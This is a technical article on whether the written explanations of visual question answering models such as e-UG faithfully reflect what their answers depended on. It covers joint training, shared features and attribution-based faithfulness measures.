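# Shared and separate representations in multimodal models that answer and explain, and what they mean for faithfulness

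## Models that answer a question about an image and explain the answer

In visual question answering, a system answers an ordinary-language question about an image. Some systems also write a sentence explaining the answer, which they learn to do by training on explanations that people wrote. This sentence can read well and be true of the image but still misdescribe what the answer depended on.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes a system that is shown a photograph of people on a tennis court and asked, "What sport are they playing?" It answers "tennis" and gives the explanation "They are holding tennis rackets", which study participants found convincing. But heat maps of the image regions that contributed to each output differ. The explanation seems to come from the rackets alone, while the answer also depended on the players and their surroundings, in particular the net.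 Ambsdorf infers that the system might still have answered "tennis" if the rackets had not been in the picture. Removing the rackets and running the system again would give stronger evidence than the heat maps do. If this inference is right, anyone who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the system to fail on a court where the players had put their rackets down.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

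These systems usually have two parts. The answer predictor (many papers call it the task module) produces the answer, and the explanation generator (the explanation module) writes the explanation. Both use representations, also called features, which are arrays of numbers that a neural network computes from its input on the way to an output. A representation is shared if the system computes both the answer and the explanation from it. In *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023) sort these designs by whether developers train the explanation generator jointly with the answer predictor or afterwards, on top of a finished one. They also distinguish introspective explanations, which concern a model's internal logic, from justifications, which make its output easier for people to understand. The tennis sentence works well as a justification, but it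 apparently does a poor job of describing the model's internal logic.

The usual terms for that difference are plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. If a system answered "tennis" for every picture that contained a large green rectangle, "There is a large green rectangle" would be a faithful explanation, but few people would find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as the power to convince, whether or not the model's answer was correct.

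*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) adds a third property, correctness. An explanation is correct if it gives a valid argument for the answer, regardless of how the model reached that answer. The tennis sentence is correct as well as plausible, because rackets in people's hands are good evidence of tennis, but neither property shows whether the sentence is faithful.

The difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it departs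 from the model. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which tasks and inputs. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws the same distinction and still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and the conclusions of indirect tests vary with the task and the model.

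### How e-UG works

Ambsdorf studied e-UG, a system that *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) introduced along with a benchmark for comparing such systems. The system predicts answers with UNITER, a transformer network for images and text, and generates explanations with the 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2.

An object detector first picks out regions of the image and turns each one into a vector of visual features, to which e-UG adds the region's location. UNITER processes these regions together with the question's word pieces and returns one vector for each region and word piece. These vectors are contextualised, so the vector for the region with the net also carries information about the other regions and the question. UNITER's pre-training encourages this. *UNITER* (2019) describes blanking out a random 15% of the image regions and training the network to recover the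 missing features, or the kind of object, from the remaining regions and the text.

A single linear layer then turns UNITER's output into a score for each possible answer. Each score is a weighted sum of the output features, so most of the computation needed to find the answer has to happen inside UNITER.

GPT-2 receives UNITER's vectors for the image regions and question words, followed by the question and the predicted answer as plain text. UNITER's vectors are the same length as GPT-2's word vectors, so they need no conversion. GPT-2 then writes the explanation one token at a time, always picking the most probable next token. The image therefore reaches GPT-2 only through UNITER, while the question reaches it both through UNITER and as text. Ambsdorf later removed the text inputs to see what would change.

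Kayser and colleagues train both parts at once, on the sum of an answer loss and an explanation loss. With the standard loss for language models, this is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, h, q, a)$$

Here $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the words of the human-written explanation, $h$ are UNITER's vectors, and $q$ and $a$ are the question and answer as text. The explanation loss falls as GPT-2 gives that explanation a higher probability. Because this loss depends on $h$, training on explanations also changes UNITER, including the features used to predict the answer.

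### Answering first or explaining first

e-UG answers before it explains. So does PJ-X, an earlier system by Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, who argue that the generator needs the image, the question and the answer to write anything relevant. Their example is a photograph of police motorcycles with the question "Can these people arrest someone?" and the answer "Yes". Without the question and the answer, a generator has no reason to mention that these are Vancouver police. The price of this order is that the answer already stands when the generator starts. Nothing in the explanation can alter it, and nothing in the design obliges the generator to mention what the answer depended on.

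A model can instead write the explanation first and derive the answer from it. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, compared the two orders on a text-only task in which the system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In the answer-first version, a classifier chose the label and a generator wrote the explanation from the same encoding of the two sentences. The generator also received the correct label in training and the classifier's label in testing. In the explain-first version, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues then graded explanations from the first 100 test examples by hand.

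| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain first, with attention over the input words | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two points but produced many more correct explanations. Comparing the explanations is somewhat unfair to the answer-first model, because Camburu and colleagues selected that model for its label accuracy and the others for how well they predicted human explanations. The last column measures correctness, not faithfulness.

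The explain-first order guarantees that the label depends on the input only through the written explanation, which the answer-first order does not. But the second network does not have to use the explanation as a human reader would. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from wording, since a phrase like "does not imply" suggests a neutral label whatever the sentence is about.

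The guarantee also does not cover the first network, which might in effect pick a label from some quirk of the hypothesis and then generate an explanation to match. Camburu and colleagues partly address this worry by showing that networks given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations, so shortcuts that produce correct labels rarely produce correct explanations. A system that explains its answers correctly is therefore less likely to rely on shortcuts alone, but it could still pick the label by a shortcut and compose the explanation from the rest of the input.

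Explaining first is hard with images because one sentence must include every visual detail that the answer requires. Even in text, explaining first can hurt performance more than it does on e-SNLI. Ambsdorf cites a study by Wiegreffe and colleagues in which it clearly lowered both accuracy and explanation quality on a dataset with more possible labels. Most of the systems in Kayser and colleagues' benchmark answer first, although some newer models merge the answering and explaining parts into one.

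### What the training explanations record

VQA-X, one of two datasets that recur in this research, has about 29,500 training items, each with an image, a question, an answer and a human explanation. Park and colleagues, who collected it, avoided questions like "What is the color of the banana?" because people struggle to explain such answers. They favoured questions that only someone aged nine or over could answer, and added pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. Kayser and colleagues treat the task as a choice among 3,129 answer classes. Because VQA-X is small, they first trained the answer predictors on a much larger set of questions and answers without explanations. e-UG's answer predictor therefore learned to answer questions, on whatever grounds, before its training included any human explanations.

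The second dataset, e-SNLI-VE, has about 401,700 training items and only three classes. The system gets an image and a sentence and decides whether the image entails the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premises in the text-only task were captions of photographs, and an earlier project had replaced each caption with its photograph. Kayser and colleagues then added the explanations from e-SNLI, which annotators had written from two sentences and the correct label, without seeing the photograph. One explanation, for a picture of an accordion player, relies on "child" being a synonym for "young girl", a phrase that occurs only in the missing caption. They filtered out many such cases, and in a sample they checked by hand, the share of bad explanations in the training data fell from about 36% to 25%.

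A more basic difficulty is that the human explanations used for training, even if perfect, do not record why a model answered as it did. *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an early account of VQA-X, reports that annotators received an image, a question and an answer, and wrote what should follow the word "because". They gave people's reasons for the right answer, and none of them saw a model.

On average, the explanation loss is lowest when the generator gives each sentence the probability that people would write it, given $h$, $q$ and $a$. How the linear layer used $h$ to reach the answer affects this loss only through the answer itself. Suppose the model answered "tennis" because of the net, but the annotator wrote about rackets. A sentence about rackets then gets a lower loss than a faithful sentence about the net. Training on this loss therefore rewards plausibility, and it produces faithful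 explanations only where the model's reasons happen to match the annotator's, which they may often do.

Kayser and colleagues' results show how well a generator can do just by producing plausible text. For a tennis photograph with the question from Ambsdorf's example, they print the explanations of four systems with quite different answer predictors. All four mention someone holding a racket, and two use identical words. This is unsurprising for a picture with rackets in it, so the explanations reveal little about any particular predictor. They also trained a GPT-2 that received the question and answer but no image. On e-SNLI-VE, its explanations scored 81.1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the human text, against 81.7 for e-UG. Human raters were harder to satisfy, giving e-UG 68.9 out of 100 on this dataset and only 59.4 to a system that received no information about the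 image except a list of detected objects.

Human ratings do not measure faithfulness either. The raters judged whether the explanation justified the answer, which they could do without knowing anything about the model. Explanations of wrong answers also count as zero in the benchmark's overall score, even if they describe exactly how the system went wrong, which might be the most useful explanation it could produce. Kayser and colleagues leave faithfulness to future work.

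Better annotation would not solve this. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They add that, for much the same reason, nobody can supply faithful explanations as training examples. They use this design, a generator trained on human explanations, as their example of a method that produces plausible explanations without guaranteeing that they are faithful. Any link between e-UG's explanation and its answer must therefore come from the features shared by the parts of the model that produce them.

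## Why joint training does not force the two parts to use the same features

Joint training does not guarantee that the answer and the explanation use the same features. Both losses shape one representation, and *e-ViL* correctly says that the model is "forced to learn a representation" from which both outputs can be extracted. But each output can depend on a different part of that representation.

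### Two gradients into one encoder

The encoder is the part that computes the shared representation $h$, and a head is any part that turns $h$ into an output. In e-UG, UNITER is the encoder, the linear layer is the answer head and GPT-2 is the explanation head. We write $\theta$ for the encoder's weights, $\phi$ for the answer head's and $\psi$ for the explanation head's. The joint loss $\mathcal{L}$ is still the answer loss plus the explanation loss. The answer loss depends only on $h$ and $\phi$, and the explanation loss depends only on $h$ and $\psi$ if we ignore the text inputs to GPT-2.

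Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step against its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. The gradients are

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}, \qquad \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = J^\top\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}}{\partial h} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}}{\partial h}\right)$$

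where $J$ records how each feature in $h$ responds to each encoder weight.

The answer head's weights change only to reduce the answer loss, and the explanation head's only to reduce the explanation loss. The encoder is trained on both losses, and their gradients add. A head reads a feature if changing the feature would change the head's output. The gradient from the answer loss therefore involves only features that the answer head reads, and the gradient from the explanation loss only features that the explanation head reads. The encoder learns to supply features that either head can use. Neither loss depends on whether the heads read the same features, so if the outputs are equally good, the total loss is the same whether the two sets of features are identical or don't overlap at all.

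### The court and the racket

In a toy version of the tennis example, $x_1$ is 1 if the picture shows a tennis court and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 if it shows a racket and 0 otherwise. Every training picture shows both or neither. The encoder keeps both features, so $h = (x_1, x_2)$. The answer head computes a score for "tennis", $a = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the explanation head computes a score for writing "They are holding tennis rackets", $e = v_1x_1 + v_2x_2$. Both scores should be 1 for tennis pictures and 0 for the rest, and each loss is the squared error.

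Because $x_1 = x_2$ in every training picture, the answer loss depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$ and is zero whenever that sum is 1. The same goes for $v_1 + v_2$ and the explanation loss. Many pairs of heads therefore reach a joint loss of zero, but they respond differently to a picture of a court from which someone has erased the racket:

| Answer head $(w_1, w_2)$ | Explanation head $(v_1, v_2)$ | Joint loss in training | "Tennis" score without the racket | Racket-sentence score without the racket |
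|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the situation that Ambsdorf suspected in e-UG. Erasing the racket removes the explanation but does not change the answer. Ordinary test pictures would not reveal this, because courts and rackets still appear together in them, so all four rows give the same answers and explanations.

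In the second row, both heads read only the court, so they share all their features. The sentence still explains the answer incorrectly, because it mentions a racket that did not affect the answer. The last row is the only one where the sentence names what the answer depended on. Even in this tiny model, shared features are not enough for faithfulness, because the sentence also has to name the feature that both heads read.

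Gradient descent does not determine which row the model ends up in. With the encoder fixed and $x_1 = x_2$ throughout, the gradients for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal at every step, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ never changes. Each head therefore keeps whatever difference in weight between the court and the racket it had at the start of joint training.

Adding photographs of courts without rackets to the training data would push the two parts towards separate features. The answer for these photographs is still "tennis", but an annotator would write about the net instead of the racket. The "tennis" score must then depend only on $x_1$ and the racket-sentence score only on $x_2$, so the only heads with zero loss are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Shared features could also reach zero loss when the two cues always occurred together, but they no longer can, because people mention what they see, including things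 the answer does not depend on.

### How much room the encoder has

The toy encoder could hold two features. If it could hold only one, say $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, both heads would have to use the same mixture of court and racket, and erasing the racket would weaken both outputs in the same proportion. A narrow encoder therefore makes shared features more likely.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied the effect of width in models with one shared module and a separate output module for each task. In their linear case, the best solution for each task on its own is a single direction in the input space. They proved that if the shared module is at least as wide as the number of tasks, so at least two wide for two tasks, there is an optimum in which it stores every task's direction and each output module picks out its own.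 Training on one task then does not help the others.

The proof shows that such an optimum exists, but training may not find it. The proof also applies to outputs that are single numbers. Generating a sentence involves many choices among thousands of words, so the proof gives no threshold for e-UG. Still, UNITER passes on a full vector for every image region and word piece, with no narrower layer before either head. That seems to leave plenty of room for features that only one head uses.

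In an experiment on six text-classification tasks, Wu, Zhang and Ré varied the width of a shared network from 5 to 500. The best shared width was 100, while the best widths of six separately trained networks added up to 1,205. At its best width, the shared network averaged 85.1% accuracy, against 82.6% for the separate networks. But accuracy at classifying questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7% with sharing. A narrow module makes tasks share, which can reduce accuracy on some of them. However, accuracy does not directly show which features each task used. The networks are also small, and the paper contrasts its result with theory about models that have far more capacity than they need.

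In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small two-headed networks with different numbers of hidden neurons on inputs of four binary features. One head's task used only the first two features and the other's used only the last two, so the tasks shared no input features. In the hardest pairing, each head had to report whether its two features differed. With three hidden neurons, the heads averaged 88% and 86% accuracy. With four, both averaged 98%, and with seven or more, every run fitted both tasks.

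They also trained each task alongside different partner tasks and combined the results into a statistic that cannot exceed 2 if a task's results do not depend on its partner. The statistic averaged 2.31 with three neurons and settled at 2.00 from about six. A similar but smaller excess appeared when they adapted Qwen3-8B, a large language model, with few trainable parameters, and it disappeared as they added more. They argue that with enough capacity the heads of a network may converge as if they were separate networks. A value of 2 or less does not establish this, so it remains an assumption. If it holds for systems like e-UG, adding capacity makes it easier for the answer and the explanation to use different features.

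Some theory of multi-task learning seems more encouraging about sharing, but only because it assumes that tasks share features. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026), for example, assumes that the tasks share a low-dimensional set of directions and studies how accurately these can be estimated from data. Directions that the tasks represent only weakly limit that accuracy. This analysis does not settle whether answers and explanations share such directions in the first place.

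### A pull towards sharing from small weights

The losses are indifferent between the rows of the table, but training usually involves more than the losses. Many developers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and gradient descent from small starting weights can have a similar effect. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out what this implies for a simple network in which each input feature has one hidden weight, used by both outputs, and a separate output weight for each. Among all solutions that fit the training data, the one with the smallest squared weights minimises

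$$2\sum_{d}\sqrt{(\beta_d^{\text{answer}})^2 + (\beta_d^{\text{explanation}})^2}$$

where $\beta_d$ is the total weight of feature $d$ in an output. Using one feature for both outputs is cheaper than using two because the outputs can share its hidden weight.

In the tennis example, the weight decay penalty is $2(1+1) = 4$ if the answer head reads only the court and the explanation head reads only the racket. It is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, if both heads read only the court or if both rely equally on the court and the racket. By the triangle inequality, this is the smallest possible penalty, and a solution reaches it only if both heads divide their reliance between the two cues in the same way. Unlike the joint loss, weight decay therefore favours matching features in this simple network. It does not favour any particular features, though, so it does not favour the faithful last row over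 the second.

This pull is real but probably weak in practice. A small penalty can affect which solution training reaches when several fit about equally well, but it cannot outweigh the losses where the answer and the explanation need different information. In Lippl and Lindsey's simulations, jointly trained networks benefited from features that two tasks shared and still learned the features that only one of them needed. The argument also assumes that training starts from small weights, whereas e-UG starts from large networks already strongly shaped by earlier training.

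### What the parts learned before joint training

In the toy case, each head kept the preference it started with. e-UG's two parts start from very different training. UNITER was pre-trained on images with blanked-out regions, which rewards keeping almost everything in the picture, and for VQA-X it also began training on answers before any explanations were introduced. GPT-2 was trained to continue web text, without images. Ambsdorf argues that such separate pre-training makes faithful explanations harder to learn, and suggests that the shared features on e-SNLI-VE may hold most of the image's information, so that the two parts select different features from it.

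The answer and explanation heads are more likely to use the same features if the encoder has already discarded whatever the answer does not need. If the toy encoder had learned from answers alone and dropped the racket, an explanation head added later could read only the court. Joint training can undo this, because encoding the racket lowers the explanation loss. In this respect, training the explanation generator afterwards on a frozen answer predictor may encourage shared features more than joint training does. A bottleneck, which deliberately restricts the shared representation, can also limit what the explanation head reads.

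### What conflicting gradients can and cannot show

Much recent work on multi-task learning looks for trouble in the encoder's gradients. Let $g_a$ and $g_e$ be the gradients of the answer loss and the explanation loss with respect to the encoder's weights. A small joint training step of size $\eta$ changes the answer loss by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 + g_a \cdot g_e\right)$$

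If $g_a \cdot g_e$ is positive, the explanation gradient helps reduce the answer loss. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and the answer loss rises if the conflict is strong enough. Researchers usually report the cosine between the gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Whether tasks conflict depends a good deal on the tasks. Perhaps the closest case to training a model to answer and explain is *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026), which trained a system to write reports and perform auxiliary clinical tasks. The gradients conflicted in 53.8% of cases. *MTV* (2026) trained one vision encoder on several objectives, including matching images with text and estimating depth, and found mild agreement. The average gradient cosines for pairs of objectives ranged from 0.14 to 0.27, with conflict in about 16% to 24% of batches. In Wu, Zhao and colleagues' small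 network, the average cosine was most negative, about −0.81, with three hidden neurons. It generally moved towards zero as the network widened but stayed negative.

It is also unclear how much harm gradient conflict does. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) notes that many studies treat it as a main reason that training on one task worsens performance on another. But the paper also notes that an obvious fix, replacing shared parameters with task-specific ones, leads to overfitting in transformers.

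The cosine between the two gradients is the wrong measure for faithfulness because it doesn't show whether the heads use the same features. In the first row of the table, while the heads still make errors, the answer gradient changes only how the encoder computes the court feature, and the explanation gradient changes only how it computes the racket feature. Their cosine is exactly zero, so a method designed to remove conflict would change nothing, even though the heads have no features in common. Conversely, two heads that read the same feature can conflict sharply if one loss would fall when the feature grows and the other when it shrinks.

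*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) treats a cosine near zero between two tasks' gradients as a sign that the tasks are independent. In its experiments on predicting properties of molecules, such interpretations became less reliable as the tasks shared fewer examples. e-UG would have enough shared examples, because every item in its joint training has both an answer and an explanation. A near-zero cosine there would be a useful warning that answering and explaining may be independent, but other methods, such as attribution scores, are needed to show which inputs each output depends on.

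### Better image features can help answers and not explanations

If answers and explanations need different information, improving the image features could help one and not the other. *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning* (2022) compares image features by training versions of T5, a language model pre-trained only on text, to write both an answer and an explanation from a question and a set of image features. One version received features from an object detector, and another from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. The study used VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and VCR, a dataset of questions about film scenes.

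| Dataset | Answer accuracy, object features | Answer accuracy, CLIP features | Explanation plausibility, object features | Explanation plausibility, CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 72.3 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 72.5 | 74.7 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
| VCR | 57.8 | 58.1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

CLIP features raised accuracy by more than two points on two datasets, while human ratings of the explanations stayed level or fell slightly. Removing the image on VQA-X lowered accuracy to 43.4% but plausibility only to 70.8. On e-SNLI-VE, explanations written without the image scored 65.4, slightly above those written with CLIP features. Much of what makes an explanation convincing evidently comes from the question, the answer and the language model.

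The scores in the table are not strictly comparable. Annotators rated only explanations of correct answers, so each version was scored on a somewhat different set of pictures, and without an image the model gets mostly the easier questions right. The ratings also measure plausibility, and a model could use the new features for both outputs without writing explanations that people find more plausible. Still, the results are what we would expect if answers depend on visual details that explanations don't need. Since a single model writes both outputs here, separate heads cannot be the only cause of such a difference.

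### Whether explanations help the answer predictor learn

If the explanation loss shapes the features that the answer head uses, training on explanations might improve the answers. *e-ViL* suggests that explanations could act as "learning instructions", and compares answer predictors trained alone with ones trained jointly. Joint training raised e-UG's accuracy from 80.0% to 80.5% on VQA-X, from 79.4% to 79.5% on e-SNLI-VE and from 69.3% to 69.8% on VCR. PJ-X's accuracy fell by half a percentage point on e-SNLI-VE and rose by the same amount on VCR.

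The exception is FME, a system by Wu and Mooney that Kayser and colleagues re-implemented. It gained 2.3 points on e-SNLI-VE and 13.2 on VCR, where its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 48.9%. That gain is too large to dismiss as noise without a rerun. But FME started far below e-UG on VCR, so the explanations may have compensated for poor training on the answers. A stronger predictor may have less to gain.

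For e-UG, the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The VQA-X test set has about 2,000 questions, so half a point is roughly ten questions, and the standard error of an 80% score is about 0.9 points. Ambsdorf's experiments, which include six versions of e-UG with different inputs to GPT-2, indicate roughly how much accuracy varies between training runs. In two versions, GPT-2 received no features from UNITER, so the explanation loss could not reach the answer predictor.

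| What GPT-2 received | Explanation loss reaches UNITER | VQA-X accuracy | e-SNLI-VE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer (standard e-UG) | Yes | 77.50 | 79.15 |
| Features and answer | Yes | 80.04 | 79.17 |
| Features and question | Yes | 80.04 | 78.95 |
| Features only | Yes | 79.53 | 78.89 |
| Question and answer | No | 79.48 | 79.10 |
| Answer only | No | 80.17 | 78.88 |

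On VQA-X, accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 80.2%, and the version in which GPT-2 received only the answer scored highest. That version scored lowest on e-SNLI-VE, though all six versions were within 0.3 points of each other there. The four versions that trained UNITER on explanations averaged 79.3% on VQA-X, and the other two averaged 79.8%. Both groups averaged 79.0% on e-SNLI-VE. Ambsdorf concludes that the gains reported for e-UG probably came from random variation in training, which seems right.

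These runs do not rule out a small benefit. Each version had only one run, and Ambsdorf chose checkpoints based on answers and explanations together, so some versions may have lost a little accuracy in exchange for better explanations. Equal accuracy also would not prove that the heads use different features, since the explanation loss could change how the model reaches its answers without changing how often they are right. A fairer comparison would train each version from several random starts and choose checkpoints by answer accuracy alone.

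## Measuring whether an answer and its explanation depend on the same inputs

Attribution methods score how much each input feature contributed to an output. Researchers can compare the scores for the answer with those for the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists this comparison among current ways to test written explanations. Researchers can also edit the input and check whether the explanation mentions an edit that changed the answer, or alter the model's hidden states and compare the effects on both outputs.

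### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to a feature, which shows how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Gradients can mislead where the output has levelled off. Suppose a "tennis" score is $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the amount of net in view. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though removing the net entirely would lower the score from 1 to 0.

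Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this problem. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for missing information, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by $x - x' = 2$ gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. In general, the attributions of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

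In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Researchers still use the method on vision-language models. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), for example, applies it with eight steps, a black image, and padding tokens in place of the user's text.

### Attributions for a whole sentence

An answer like "tennis" is a single output, so its attributions are straightforward. An explanation is harder because GPT-2 writes it one token at a time, and no gradient can pass through the choice of a token. Ambsdorf therefore computes integrated gradients for each explanation token separately and adds them up:

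$$r_{e,j} = \sum_t IG_j(F_t)$$

Here $F_t$ is the model's score for the $t$-th token of the explanation, and $r_{e,j}$ is the total attribution of input feature $j$. The total covers only the original inputs, not the influence of explanation words already written. For example, if "They are holding tennis" makes "rackets" almost certain, the total omits much of what produced "rackets".

The two parts of e-UG also split text differently. In Ambsdorf's example, the tokenizer used by models like UNITER cuts "splendour" into four pieces, and GPT-2's cuts it into two. Adding up the attributions of a word's pieces gives one number per word, so the two parts' attributions can be compared word by word. For images, the units are the detected regions that UNITER receives, so the attributions show which regions mattered but not which pixels.

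### What the similarity score means

Ambsdorf compares the answer's attributions $r_a$ with the explanation's attributions $r_e$ by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The score for each modality, meaning the text or the image, is

$$S = 0.5\,(1 + \cos(r_a, r_e))$$

and the overall score is the average of the two. Rescaling makes the score run from 0 to 1, but it also makes it easy to misread. A score of 0.5 means that the cosine is zero. It does not mean that the explanation is half faithful.

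In the court-and-racket model, an answer and its explanation can score 0.5 even when they depend on no inputs in common. For a picture with both a court and a racket, and a baseline with neither, integrated gradients returns the weights of each linear head. If the answer head uses only the court and the explanation head uses only the racket, the attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, which gives a score of 0.5. The other three pairs of heads in the earlier table each score 1.

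A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the answer and the explanation use different inputs. Scores below 0.5 mean that features tend to push the two outputs in opposite directions. For example, the heads (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also fit the training pictures perfectly, and both read both features. But their cosine is −0.8 and their score is 0.1, well below that of two heads that share nothing. Similarly, when e-UG answered "no" to a question about protective gear and explained, "he is skateboarding", the image score was 0.03, although the answer and the explanation depended on much the same regions. The skateboarder slightly lowered the model's score for "no" and raised its scores for the words of the explanation.

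The cosine also does not depend on how large the attributions are. This is deliberate, because adding up attributions over many explanation tokens produces larger totals than a single answer does. But when an image barely affects either output, the score compares two sets of small attributions that may be mostly noise. Ambsdorf suspects this happens with e-UG on e-SNLI-VE, where the image scores cluster around 0.5.

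### Why similarity is necessary but not sufficient

The case for the score starts with Ambsdorf's argument that a generator would have to model an answer predictor's behaviour to explain it faithfully on a large and varied set of inputs. An explanation that depended on inputs that did not affect the answer would be based on irrelevant information, and one that did not depend on inputs that strongly affected the answer could not reliably mention them. Either way, the explanations would sometimes be wrong, so consistently faithful explanations imply similar attributions for the answer and the explanation.

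The converse fails, because two functions can depend on the same input and still do different things. Ambsdorf gives an example with two functions of a pair of numbers. One returns the second number, so (12, 3) gives 3. The other returns 1 if the second number is not zero and −1 if it is. Both depend only on the second number, so their attributions point in the same direction, with a cosine of 1, but a description of one function would be a poor account of the other.

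Ambsdorf nevertheless conjectures that similar attributions across a large set of complex tasks do indicate faithful modelling, because it is hard to see how a counterexample would arise there. The court-and-racket model suggests one way. When both heads use only the court, their attributions match on every picture, but the explanation still names the racket. Cues that usually appear together, like courts and rackets, are common in photographs, so the conjecture seems too optimistic.

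An explanation can also be faithful without depending on the same inputs as the answer, though these exceptions are probably less important. Suppose a predictor always recognises tennis by the net, and the generator writes "There is a tennis net" whenever it receives the answer "tennis" as text. These explanations would be faithful even if the generator never used the picture. However, the predictor would have to base the answer on the same evidence every time, which seems unlikely for most questions.

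Attribution similarity also compares only which inputs the heads depend on. Two heads could depend on the same region of the image through different internal features, for example if one used the texture of the net and the other its position. An earlier measure by Wu and Mooney, which Ambsdorf extends, did test internal features, because it compared attributions for the image at an intermediate layer.

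### Removing the features behind the explanation

Ambsdorf also adapts two measures that DeYoung and colleagues had used for highlighted words. Both start by ranking the input features by their attributions for the explanation. They then test what happens to the answer when the answer predictor loses the top features, or receives nothing else. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the predictor gives its original answer on input $x$, and let $r_k$ be the top $k$ per cent of features. Then

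$$\text{NLE-comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} \left[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k)\right]$$

$$\text{NLE-sufficiency} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} \left[m(x) - m(r_k)\right]$$

where $k$ takes the values 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and NLE stands for natural language explanation. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing what the explanation depended on should undermine the answer. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because keeping only those features should preserve the answer. In the experiments, zeros replaced removed image regions, padding tokens replaced removed words, and each modality had its own scores.

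These measures combine a test of inputs with a test of behaviour. They use attributions to find the inputs that matter to the explanation, then run the answer predictor on altered inputs. They can distinguish cases that attribution similarity cannot. In the table below, the explanation head uses only the racket, the answer head varies, and only the racket is removed or kept.

| What the answer needs | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Attribution similarity |
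|---|---|---|---|
| The court | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The racket | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one, $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Both, $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

If either the court or the racket is enough for the model to answer "tennis", removing the racket doesn't change the answer, but it does if the model needs both. Integrated gradients assigns half the attribution to each cue in both cases, so the similarity scores are identical. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether the model would still answer "tennis" without the racket.

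The three measures did not agree about which explanations were faithful, although Ambsdorf had expected them to. For individual examples, the correlation between attribution similarity and either of the other measures stayed below 0.2 across all versions of e-UG and both datasets. For standard e-UG on e-SNLI-VE, similarity correlated with sufficiency at 0.13 for text and 0.03 for images, when both correlations should have been clearly negative because low sufficiency is good. Its correlations with comprehensiveness were −0.06 and 0.04, when both should have been clearly positive. The text and image similarity scores were also almost unrelated to each other, with a correlation of 0.01, which makes their average hard to interpret.

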